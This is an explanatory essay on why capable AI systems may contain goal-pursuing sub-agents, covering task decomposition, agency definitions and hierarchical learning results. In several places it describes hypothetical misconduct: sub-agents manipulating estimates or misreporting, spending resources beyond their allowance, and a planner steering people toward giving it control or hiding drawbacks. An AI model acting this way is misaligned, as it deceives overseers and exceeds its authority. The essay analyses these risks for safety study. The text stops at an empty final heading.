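# Why capable agents tend to contain sub-agents, and whether their parts can be non-agentic

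## What does it mean for a part of a system to be an agent?

A system that solves hard problems usually divides the work. A construction firm hands the wiring to one crew and the roof to another. A chess program has one routine that lists the legal moves and another that scores positions. An AI model writing a large piece of software may start copies of itself and give each a share. Most such parts simply do a job, but some choose whatever actions they predict will get their share of the task done, much as a person would. Researchers in AI safety call these parts sub-agents. Sub-agents matter because a part that works hard at its own share can damage the whole. This raises the questions of whether very capable systems will tend to contain sub-agents, and whether people could build equally capable systems from parts that pursue no goals.

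*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is itself built from parts, gives the example of an AI system that builds houses and needs stairs for them. The system can search over staircases, which means it generates many designs, scores each one, returns the best and stops. Or it can start up something that cares about stairs. Here, caring about stairs means only that it picks its actions because it predicts they will lead to stairs, and would pick other actions if it predicted otherwise.

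A search for a good staircase and a part that cares only about stairs will usually produce the same staircase. They differ when the house no longer needs one. If the client decides on a bungalow, nobody runs the search. A part that cares only about stairs, however, now has a reason to keep the upper floor in the plans. If it is capable enough, it can understate the cost of a second story or order the timber before anyone cancels. Demski and Garrabrant give a more harmful example, in which an agent that wants to save the world spends much of its time making money and starts a sub-agent that tries only to make money. The sub-agent may then suggest plans that look like ordinary money-making but in fact destroy the world to make more. A search can also return a bad plan, but it does not ordinarily try to manipulate whoever reads the plan.

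### Goals and means

A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. A terminal goal is one that the system holds for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it holds only as a means to another. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the distinction exact with a very small decision system. Someone's sister has an infection. There are two possible actions, to give her penicillin or not, and two possible outcomes: she lives (utility 1) or she dies (utility 0). Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. The system computes the expected utility of each action A over the outcomes O,

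EU(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A),

which comes to 0.9 for giving the penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it, and takes the higher. Penicillin appears nowhere in the utility function U. All its value sits in the probabilities, so that if the system came to believe that penicillin caused the disease, the value would vanish while the terminal goal stayed exactly as it was.

Instrumental goals aren't useful in a system this small, because each action leads straight to an outcome. They become useful when reaching an outcome takes several steps. If some state B nearly always leads to the desired result C, however the planner reaches B, then the planner can work out the route from B to C once and treat getting to B as a separate, smaller problem. B is then a subgoal, an intermediate result that the planner seeks because it helps to reach the overall goal.

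The shortcut works only while the regularity holds. A person who wants chocolate from the supermarket needs to get into the car, but won't tear off the door with a steam shovel to do so, and will put down the car keys on hearing that the shop has run out of chocolate. People can easily change or drop the subgoal because they still have the original goal in mind.

A separate part may not have the system's wider purpose in mind. The house-building system holds stairs as an instrumental goal, but a sub-agent that knows only about stairs holds them, in effect, as a terminal one. It has no wider purpose, so it can't check whether stairs still serve one. Much of the worry about sub-agents starts with the possibility that a part can treat the whole system's instrumental goal as a terminal one.

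A subsystem is any part of a larger system that does some of the system's computation, whether or not it has a goal. A sub-agent is a subsystem that pursues a subgoal as an agent would. A non-agentic part, such as the staircase search, computes an answer, a prediction or a plan without acting to bring about any outcome.

### How much of an agent?

These definitions use the word "agent", but computer scientists disagree on what it means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, including a thermostat. A much narrower one, from 2023, requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period without anyone having specified the behavior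 in advance.

The most useful sense for the problem of sub-agents lies between these. An agent is a system that chooses actions, across varied circumstances, because it predicts that they will bring about some outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a very similar idea into a test, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop water as well as any agent could, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

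Agency in this sense comes in degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four characteristics that go with more of it, without setting a threshold: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how far it acts as if it had a particular objective, and how far ahead it plans. A different breakdown is more useful for examining parts, because an engineer could in principle supply each of its four features separately. An agent needs goals; situational awareness, which is an understanding of the parts of the world that bear on those goals; planning capacity, which is the ability to pick actions that further the goals given that understanding; and implementation capacity, which is the means to carry the actions out. The table applies these four features to some familiar cases.

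| | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning capacity | Implementation capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One set temperature, which the householder picks | One temperature reading | None, only a fixed rule | A switch on the heater |
| Route planner | A destination, new with each request | A map and live traffic | Strong, for roads only | None, since the driver drives |
| Chess engine | Winning the game | The whole board and nothing beyond it | Far above any human, for chess only | One legal move at a time |
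| Building contractor | The client's staircase, but also pay and reputation | The site, the client, suppliers, building rules | Open-ended | Tools, a crew, money, contracts |

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They reach the same verdict on most systems produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), because the training process adapts while the finished policy is frozen. That verdict would not apply to a trained model that can read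 a description of the change and form a new plan, as current language-model agents often can.

The route planner is more intelligent than the thermostat but in one respect less agentic, because it doesn't act on its surroundings. It can still be part of something that is clearly an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change, and in how consequential an environment), goal complexity and generality. They give Waymo's driverless car a 4 on each of the first three and a 2 on generality, and they list route planning among its subgoals, along with avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. The component that plans the route need not pursue anything for the car to pursue a destination.

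A chess engine is similar to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A chess engine picks its moves because of where they lead, so it behaves as an agent within the board. It is not aware of anything outside the board and cannot act there, so a losing engine does not try to distract its opponent, however strong its search.

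The contractor has all four features in full. If the timber yard closes, the contractor finds another. The same abilities could let the contractor pad the bill or talk the client into a grander staircase, and the goals in that row of the table explain why the contractor might. A contractor can therefore do more for a client than a drawing can, but needs more supervision.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which variables one uses to decide what causes its actions, what one accepts as a real goal, and which changes in behavior one counts as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects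 that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

The objection has some force for whole robots, which have a fairly obvious boundary, but a subsystem's boundary is chosen by the analyst. If it encloses only the staircase search, the system is a calculator. The system may well pass Kenton and colleagues' test if the boundary also includes a loop that runs the search, orders what it recommends, checks what arrives and tries again after a failure, even though the search's code is unchanged. It therefore makes sense to state the boundary and then ask whether the system inside it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

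### Procedures, optimizers and agents

A subgoal does not determine what kind of component should serve it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a continuum from a fixed procedure, to a policy with adjustable parameters, to a planner, to an open-ended generator of courses of action. Each step moves more of the decision about what the system will do from design time to run time. Foster summarizes the distinction as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

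A fixed procedure, a bounded optimizer and an open-ended agent could each supply a house with stairs. The fixed procedure divides the height between floors, say 2.70 meters, by a standard step of 18 centimeters and prints a plan with 15 steps. The bounded optimizer searches over widths, turns and materials and returns the best design it found. Its programmers chose the space of designs, the scoring rule and the time limit. The open-ended agent is told to provide the house with a staircase, is given a budget and a telephone, and decides how to do it. It may design the stairs itself or hire someone.

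The bounded optimizer is the confusing case because it does optimize. It may search hard and find designs that no architect would have thought of, but its programmers decided in advance what counts as an option and what the output is for. Foster draws roughly this line between classical planning and present-day agents. A classical planner searches within a model whose states, actions and effects engineers specified beforehand. An agent also has to discover the model as it acts, including which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether a step is reversible.

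Before using a part, engineers can inspect and test the procedure, or examine the optimizer's scoring rule and list of options. The agent's course of action does not exist yet, so they can test only what will generate it. Foster also asks which constraints a subgoal inherits when an agent sets one for itself, but does not settle the question. The house-building system may have firm instructions to respect the neighbors' property, but nothing guarantees that the subgoal "get stairs" will include them.

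### The argument in five steps

A few paragraphs of *Embedded Agency* contain most of the case for expecting sub-agents in capable systems and for worrying about them. The argument is below, in order.

1. Decomposition is efficient. Splitting a hard task into subgoals may be the only affordable way to solve it.
2. The parts optimize local aims. Each part works toward something smaller than the overall goal, since a part that carried the whole goal would be a second house-builder inside the first.
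3. Local aims differ from the overall goal. A part that pushes hard enough on its own aim will therefore sometimes act against the whole.
4. Non-agentic parts would avoid the conflict. The system can search over staircases and never create anything that cares about stairs.
5. There is a convergent incentive for parts to be agentic. For very many different aims, a part will achieve more of its aim if it is an agent, so non-agentic parts will tend to lose out or to turn into agents.

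If all five hold, the remedy in step 4 is unstable, and anyone who wants a capable system has to find a way to accommodate sub-agents.

Step 1 is uncontested, and so is step 2 if "optimize" covers a fixed procedure that merely meets a local standard. The first half of step 3 is close to true by definition, since a subgoal that never differed from the overall goal would not be smaller than it. How much harm follows is less clear. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a design in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the judging part becomes much more capable than the other, its easiest route to a good result may be to fool the part that forms the beliefs. They call this a straw design, not a realistic one, and allow that the problem might not be very hard for parts that humans design completely or for subgoals that an AI system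 sets up explicitly. They are more concerned about mesa-optimizers, which are programs that a search or training process finds and that themselves search for ways to meet an objective, often one that nobody chose.

Step 4 can be disputed in two ways. First, a non-agentic part can still do damage. For example, if the scoring rule ignores doorways, the search may return a staircase that blocks one, and the system may build it. The remedy therefore reduces the conflict without removing it. Second, making the parts non-agentic doesn't guarantee that the whole system will be. Kenton and colleagues point out that advanced reinforcement learning systems can consist of several non-agentic components that together form a goal-directed system.

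Most of the disagreement concerns step 5, and some of it comes from ambiguity about whose incentive is meant. Demski and Garrabrant assert that powerful mesa-optimizers will have a convergent incentive to be agentic. This claim covers only parts that already pursue something, so it is much easier to accept than a claim about parts in general. A hand-written staircase search has no incentives. Step 5 applies to it only if the incentive belongs to the developer or to the training process that selects among parts. Either may get better results from a part that can telephone the timber yard than from one that can only draw.

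## Why does splitting a task into subgoals save so much work?

The argument for expecting sub-agents starts from the work saved by dividing a hard task. The amount saved varies enormously, and under some conditions there is no saving.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a planner must find a sequence of d steps that reaches a goal, with b choices at each step. There are b possibilities for the first step, b² for the first two and b^d for the whole sequence. Flat search, which treats the task as a single problem, may have to examine all b^d sequences.

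Now suppose the planner knows some intermediate states that a good solution passes through, and that these cut the route into k equal legs. Each leg has d/k steps, and so b^(d/k) possible sequences. Since the planner knows where every leg starts and ends, it can search the legs one at a time. The possibilities for different legs then add up, whereas in flat search they multiply:

flat search: b^d

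search with subgoals: k · b^(d/k)

With ten choices at each of twelve steps, a flat search has to cover 10^12 (a trillion) sequences. Three known intermediate states divide the route into four legs of three steps. Each leg has 10^3 sequences, so the planner examines 4,000 in all, 250 million times fewer.

| Legs | Steps per leg | Sequences to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat search) | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
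| 2 | 6 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 600 |
| 12 | 1 | 120 |

The first cut eliminates most of the search. The placement of the cuts also matters, because the longest leg largely determines how many sequences the planner must examine. If the three intermediate states all lay near the goal, leaving one leg of nine steps and three of a single step, the planner would still have to examine just over a billion sequences.

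A planner usually has several guesses at its subgoals rather than knowing them. Say it has ten candidates for each of the three junctures between legs. It must then search 10 legs from the start to the first juncture, 100 from the first juncture to the second, 100 from the second to the third, and 10 from there to the goal. That makes 220 legs of 1,000 sequences each, or 220,000 sequences, after which picking the best chain of legs takes little extra work. This is 55 times as many sequences as the planner would search if it knew the subgoals, but flat search would still require about 4.5 million times more.

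These figures count sequences of steps, so they overstate the difficulty of tasks where many sequences lead to the same place. Walking north and then east leads to the same place as walking east and then north, so a program that remembers where it has been doesn't need to explore both. In a building of 450 squares, it never has to consider more than 450 places. Subgoals therefore save an exponential amount of work only in tasks where further steps keep leading to new situations, as in proving a theorem or writing a large program.

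Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives an extreme example. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 100^10 combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar will need only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 altogether. Without the click, knowing that the task has ten parts wouldn't help, because the burglar couldn't tell when any one dial was correct. A subgoal saves work only if the planner can tell when it has reached that subgoal.

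Simon's better-known illustration concerns two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whatever unfinished piece a watchmaker puts down to answer falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption about 4 times in 100,000 attempts, while Hora completes about nine in ten assemblies at the first attempt. Tempus therefore has to place about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon's own rough estimate was that Tempus takes some 4,000 times as long per watch.

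Hora's units help by preserving finished work, not by reducing search, since both men already know how to build a watch. Simon used the parable to explain why so many complex things in nature consist of parts within parts. He argued that complex forms can arise from simple ones much faster when stable intermediate forms exist, even by purely random processes.

### Five rooms

A learner has to work harder than a planner, because it must find out by trial and error what its actions do. *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a building with five rooms of 90 grid cells each. Its wheels slip, so one move in five takes it sideways. The effort of learning in such a grid grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, which for the whole building is 450², or 202,500.

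Hengst and colleagues split the problem between a low-level learner, which works out how to reach the doors within a room, and a high-level planner, which chooses which rooms to cross. This reduces the effort to 5 × 90² + 5², or 40,525, about a fifth of the original. The rooms are also identical except for their doorways, so the robot can apply what it learns in one room to all five. That reduces the effort further to 90² + 5², or 8,125, about a twenty-fifth of the original. These numbers describe how the effort grows and do not measure running time, but in simulation the divided learner settled on the shortest route sooner.

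Splitting a task into subgoals saves work in several ways, one of which is to shorten the horizon. Within a room, the next door is never far away, so the learner solves short problems instead of one long one. This accounts for the first fivefold reduction.

Splitting a task also saves work because the search for each subgoal can ignore variables that make no difference to it. The low-level learner discards the label that records which room the robot is in, because a square near the north wall works the same way in every room. A house-building system can likewise design stairs without considering the color of the roof tiles. If its search included twenty possible tile colors, it would have to consider twenty versions of every partial staircase.

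The second fivefold reduction comes from reusing solutions, which dropping the room label makes possible. Reuse saves work only when the same subproblem comes up again, as when a firm builds fifty identical houses and designs the staircase once. If the firm builds only one house, it still saves work by ignoring the tiles when it designs the staircase, but it gains nothing from reuse.

### Proofs about learning

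For many years the evidence that hierarchies help learners was mostly experimental. Theorists have since proved several results, and each depends on assumptions about what the learner already has. Most of them concern regret, which is the reward that a learner gives up by not having acted optimally from the beginning. Over K episodes (separate attempts at the task) it is

Regret(K) = Σ (V* − V_k), summed over k = 1, …, K,

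where V* is the expected reward of the best policy and V_k that of the policy the learner used in episode k.

*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) constructs a family of tasks in which the learner walks down a branching tree. Almost every leaf leads to the exits with probability 1/2, but one special leaf does so slightly more often, and only the correct exit pays a reward. A learner without the hierarchy must search for the special leaf. On at least one distribution of these tasks, its regret over N episodes is at least of order 2^(W/2) · √(H²N), where H is the length of an episode and W limits the number of steps needed to cross a region of the task. A learner with the hierarchy already knows the special leaf, and its regret is at most of order √(H²N). When W is 20, these bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000.

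This shows that a hierarchy can save an exponential amount of exploration, but not that it usually does, because Chua and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the difference between the two learners and gave one of them a perfect hierarchy. The tasks are also tabular, meaning the learner can list every state separately, which is impossible for most real problems.

Other bounds apply to a much wider range of tasks but give smaller savings. They use options, which are pieces of behavior such as walking to the north door. Each option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) bounds the regret of a learner that is given its options and only has to learn when to use each one. If there are as many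 options as basic actions, the main term of this bound is smaller than the flat learner's by a factor equal to the average length of an option.

Both bounds in that comparison were loose. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, found a tighter one. With S states, A actions, O options, and d decisions per episode of H steps, regret grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

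H√(SAKH) for the flat learner, and H√(SOKd) for the learner with options,

once the number of episodes is large. With equally many options and actions, and options that last ten steps, d is H/10 and the saving is √10, or about threefold. The more precise analysis therefore gives the more modest advantage. The options must also be good ones. If no combination of them reproduces the best behavior, the learner falls short by a fixed amount in every episode, however long it practices.

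What if nobody supplies the options? The 2023 paper by Drappo and colleagues also analyzes a learner that first practices each option by itself and then learns to combine them. Its regret bound grows as K^(2/3), and the flat learner's as K^(1/2), so the flat learner wins eventually. If each option covers a fraction α of the states, the actions and the horizon, the bounds favor the hierarchy for up to about

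K = H²S²A / (α^16 · O²)

episodes. Halving α multiplies this limit by 65,536, so small options can keep the advantage for a very long time. But the result assumes that the best policy for each option, learned separately, is exactly what the best overall policy would do in that region. For the question of sub-agents this is a large assumption, because it removes in advance any conflict between the part's aim and the overall goal.

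Drappo and colleagues (2024) replace the two separate phases with alternating rounds. The learner improves its choice of options while the options stay fixed, then improves the options while its way of choosing stays fixed, doubling the number of episodes each round. They identify classes of problems in which this beats flat learning from scratch. Their bound contains coefficients that reflect how much the states visited differ from one policy to another. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had shown these coefficients to be small.

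Jonsson and colleagues ask instead how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a nearly optimal policy with high confidence. Their learner trains both levels at once. Consider a building of R rooms, each with S states and A actions, where an episode consists of L legs of H steps and the only reward is for reaching the goal. To come within ε of the best value, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are of order

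R · S · A · L²H²/ε² for the flat learner, and S · A · L²H²/ε² for the hierarchical one.

The saving equals the number of rooms, R. When the learner can collect rewards along the way, the hierarchical bound is less favorable and gives a saving only if R is larger than H², where H is the number of steps per leg. With ten steps per leg, that means more than 100 rooms.

Jonsson and colleagues also ran both algorithms on buildings of small rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow at 121 rooms, while the hierarchical one continued to 324, and the number of episodes it needed grew only with the square root of the number of rooms. In small buildings, the hierarchical algorithm found a good policy sooner but took longer to certify its answer.

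The proof requires that all rooms work alike and that the learner knows how the building divides. It also requires that any part with a nearly optimal local score leave the learner in nearly the same places as the best part would, and collect nearly the same reward for the overall task. This last condition easily fails. For example, if a room has two exits, worth 1 and 0.99 by the local score, a part that uses the second exit scores almost perfectly but leaves the robot in a different place. All the examples that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy the condition involve parts that always finish in a single state. Even when the condition holds, the learner finds the best policy that the division allows, which is usually not the best policy overall.

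### When the saving disappears

Finding good subgoals can take more computation than they save. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied value iteration, a standard planning method that passes repeatedly over all the states and improves its estimate of how good each one is. They proved that finding the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes is NP-hard, even when every action's outcome is certain. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most doubt that one exists. Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee, and the paper's approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the original task.

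The result concerns the best possible options, and a planner may do well with decent ones. It can also spread the work of finding them over many tasks. Chua and colleagues also describe a learner that practices on several related tasks, such as navigating one building with different doors locked. It looks for places where the same action has different results in different tasks, and treats those as the doors between regions. Under their conditions, this takes far less experience than mapping every task fully. The main condition is that the practice tasks vary enough that every door matters in at least one of them.

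People also seem to find useful subgoals without much computation. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, suggest that someone planning a walk from work to the post office might first plan a route to a familiar café, because the café is easy to get to and the post office is easy to reach from there. In their model, the value of a set of subgoals is the quality of the resulting plans minus the computing time spent finding those plans. To test the model, they had 806 people each learn to find their way around one of 30 small networks of eight places, then say which place they would use as a subgoal on various journeys.

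Among the theories that derive subgoals from some notion of what is optimal, a version of the search-cost model predicted these choices best, ahead of theories in which people compress their descriptions of good routes or sort places into clusters. The simple rule of picking the places that lie on the largest number of shortest paths predicted them even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this rule as a shortcut for the full calculation. Participants who more often declined to name a subgoal also tended to take longer routes, though the correlation was weak (0.29). The networks had only eight places, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people divide up a task like building a house.

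Correa and colleagues also show that the saving depends on how the planner searches. On a small grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk. A random walk may reach the goal without passing through the halfway point, so requiring it to visit that point first adds steps.

The saving also shrinks when the parts of a task interact strongly. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, while the building as a whole takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer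 per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change. Simon noted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, but that it is common in nature.

Similarly, a task divides well when the other parts need only a short summary of how one part went. The robot in the five-room building can take two routes to its goal, one with fewer doorways and one that is shorter. A planner that had information only about rooms might pick the route with the fewest. In the design of Hengst and colleagues, the low-level learner gives the planner a measure of how much effort each crossing takes, and the planner correctly chooses the shorter route through more rooms. When the researchers made the wheels slip more often, doorways became harder to get through, the effort measures changed, and the route with fewer doorways became the better one. The two levels interact,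 but only a few numbers need to pass between them.

When legs interact strongly, a few numbers are not enough. In the twelve-step task with ten candidates at each juncture, suppose that each candidate can be reached in 100 conditions that matter later, such as how much money is left or which tools are broken. There are then effectively 1,000 candidates per juncture, just over two million legs, and about two billion sequences to examine. That is 500 times fewer than in flat search, but 500,000 times more than the original 4,000. In the extreme case, every detail of how one leg ends affects all the later ones, and the planner is back to a trillion sequences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that many tasks do not divide well. Even when a task does divide, solving the parts separately can produce a worse overall result, because the best way to finish one part may be a bad way to start the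 next.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

None of these results requires the part that solves a leg to be an agent. In the twelve-step example, that part is a routine that lists 1,000 sequences and returns one that works. Hora's subassemblies only have to hold together. Simon states that his theory assumes no purposeful mechanism. The learner that Chua and colleagues study relies on a component that, given a starting point and an exit, returns a policy for getting from one to the other, much as a route planner does for a driver.

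The robot's low-level learner is closer to an agent. It corrects for slipping wheels, and during training it would learn different moves if its moves had different effects. It also uses its record of past moves to calculate the effort needed to reach each door, and the planner chooses a route from these figures. A part that preferred one particular door could misreport them so that the planner chose that door, but the low-level learner has no such preference and heads for whichever door the planner selects. The 25-fold saving comes from dividing the building and reusing what the robot learns about a room, and it would be just as large if a fixed table of moves guided the robot to each door. Concluding that capable systems will contain sub-agents therefore requires a further reason to think that a part would work better as an agent.

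## Why might a part that pursues a subgoal work better as an agent?

Dividing a task saves work whether or not the parts are agents. The main reason to make them agents is that plans can go wrong. A part that keeps acting until it reaches its subgoal can deal with problems that a part that only answers questions has to leave to something else.

### Three ways to supply the same stairs

Suppose one part of a house-building system is responsible for the stairs, and the oak for the steps does not arrive.

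If the part is a fixed procedure, it takes almost no effort to run and anyone can check its cutting list. But it prints the same list for a house with a sloping ceiling, so people there will hit their heads, and it does nothing about the oak.

A planner can take the ceiling into account. It searches thousands of designs, and if somebody types in that there is no oak, it returns a good design in pine. But a scoring rule that ignores comfort can lead to stairs too steep for carrying laundry, just as one that ignores doorways can lead to a blocked doorway. The fixed procedure avoids this side effect because it produces only one kind of staircase. If nobody types in that the oak is missing, the planner's design is as useless as the cutting list.

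An agent checks the delivery, notices that the oak is missing and gets some. It might telephone another yard, pay for express delivery or redesign the stairs around whatever is in stock. The stairs are finished on time without anyone else having to think about the oak. But the same abilities let the agent spend money meant for the roof, take the boards reserved for the kitchen floor, or tell the yard that a routine order is an emergency. These are all ways of getting oak, so an agent that did them would not be malfunctioning. A planner could recommend them, but a person would have to carry them out.

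### Learning from one's own actions

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the broadest case for agents in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, like a map service, only gives answers and leaves people to decide what to do with them, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

Parts that are agents will be more useful partly because they are faster. If a person who approves each trade accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The better the program gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. A stair planner has the same bottleneck if someone must read every drawing and telephone the yard.

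The argument about intelligence is that a part can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them. Suppose a part must find the thinnest step that will bear a certain load, and there are 1,024 possible answers. It will probably need hundreds of tests if it picks thicknesses at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. Gwern cites theoretical results showing that choosing the examples can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). He extends the idea to programs that choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, what to train on next and how to design other programs.

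Most of these examples date from the 2010s, and some now count against the conclusion. Gwern treats attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input, as a kind of action. But attention is standard in language models, including those that only predict text, and a network can weigh words differently without choosing anything for its effect on the world. Similarly, a simple fixed procedure can keep halving a range of thicknesses. AlphaGo is a better example, because it began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself and learning from the results.

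Recent experiments show more directly how training a predictive model on the results of its actions can improve it. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Besides the usual training to imitate expert demonstrations, they had the model try other actions at each point in the demonstrations and trained it to predict what happened next, without any reward. For a model with 8 billion parameters, success at shopping rose from 47.3% to 58.6%, and success at household tasks in a text-based world rose from 80.5% to 85.9%. Extra reasoning did not replace this experience, since success at shopping fell to 25.0% when the researchers instead trained the model on its own explanations of the experts' choices, without showing it where the alternatives led.

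*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for robot hands, using models that both predict how a scene will unfold and choose movements. The researchers went back to where attempts had gone wrong, collected successful and failed continuations, and trained the models to predict both but imitate only the successes. One model's average success rate in simulation rose from 64.5% to 81.2%. In tests on two of the tasks, learning from the recorded outcomes improved the predictions as well as the control, which supports Gwern's claim that acting also makes a system better at inference.

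Experience did not always help. Three other methods of updating a second model lowered its success rate from 80.7% to between 76% and 77%. With real robot hands, Zhan and colleagues' method raised the success rate from 51.0% to 71.7% at positions where the robot had succeeded at least once before, but the robot still never succeeded at the 43 positions where it had always failed.

Conversely, *From Word to World* (2025) reports that models learned to act more successfully if they had first learned to predict how their environment responds. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning worked worst on a raw model with no earlier training on the task. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

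These experiments are better evidence that agency helps in training than that it helps in use. Someone or something has to act to produce the data, but it doesn't have to be the part that learns from the data. In the shopping experiment, the researchers decided where the model would try alternatives and recorded the results. A stair planner could learn the same way from thousands of simulated building sites, and then only return designs.

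Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can never be worse. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so every policy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. If T is the set of the tool's policies, A the larger set of the agent's, and V(π) the success of policy π at the task, then

max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

Gwern adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. A part of a larger system has another problem, because V measures success at the subgoal. Suppose the best drawing scores 0.8 for both the stairs and the house, while taking the kitchen's boards scores 0.95 for the stairs but only 0.5 for the house. The agent will take the boards, so the inequality holds but the house is worse off.

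The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but engineers rarely have either. *Alpha* (2026) tested a scripted procedure and a language-model agent on a robot arm, under normal conditions and with physical and perceptual faults. Both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 trials. In another 15 trials, which tested corrupted planner output, the script succeeded every time and the agent never did. The agent's flexibility did not help on these tasks, and its planner added another possible point of failure.

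### The planner as one of its own resources

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a planner may recommend that people give it control. Suppose people ask a very capable planner for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, which include the planner itself. If it is better at running projects than anyone else available, the best plan will often put it in charge. For the stairs, the plan might be to connect the planner to the telephone and the project's bank account. The plan might also give it control less openly, by copying its software into another system that acts, or by requiring people to consult it so often that they end up just carrying out its decisions.

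One commenter objected that tools are passive and will stop after a finite task if told to. Armstrong answered that even if a planner stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still turn the planner into an agent. He is right, but the danger then depends on people adopting the plan.

Whether Armstrong's argument applies also depends on which plans the planner can consider. A program that searches only over widths, turns and materials can't return the plan "give this program a telephone", no matter how thoroughly it searches. The argument applies to planners that can represent almost any course of action and have some information about their own abilities. Current language models meet both conditions to a fair degree.

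Even then, a plan's high score does not give the planner a motive. Armstrong suggests that a tool might mislead people about this aspect of its plan, depending on how its designers programmed its preferences. But a planner that simply returns the highest-scoring plan has no reason to hide anything unless the scoring rewards plans for being accepted. If it does, the search may favor plans that hide their drawbacks, much as it favored steep stairs.

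A plan can also harm its owner without making the planner an agent. Another commenter imagined a machine with two modules, each useful for one type of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay to offset the cost. The next day, its owner has a problem of the second type. The machine treated itself as a resource, as in Armstrong's argument, but the result was only shortsighted.

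Another comment on Armstrong's essay describes a more ordinary way a tool can become an agent, in which people add one convenient ability at a time without ever deciding to build an agent. For example, somebody might let the stair planner read the delivery schedule, then send reminders to the yard, and later place small orders.

### Obstacles and wanting

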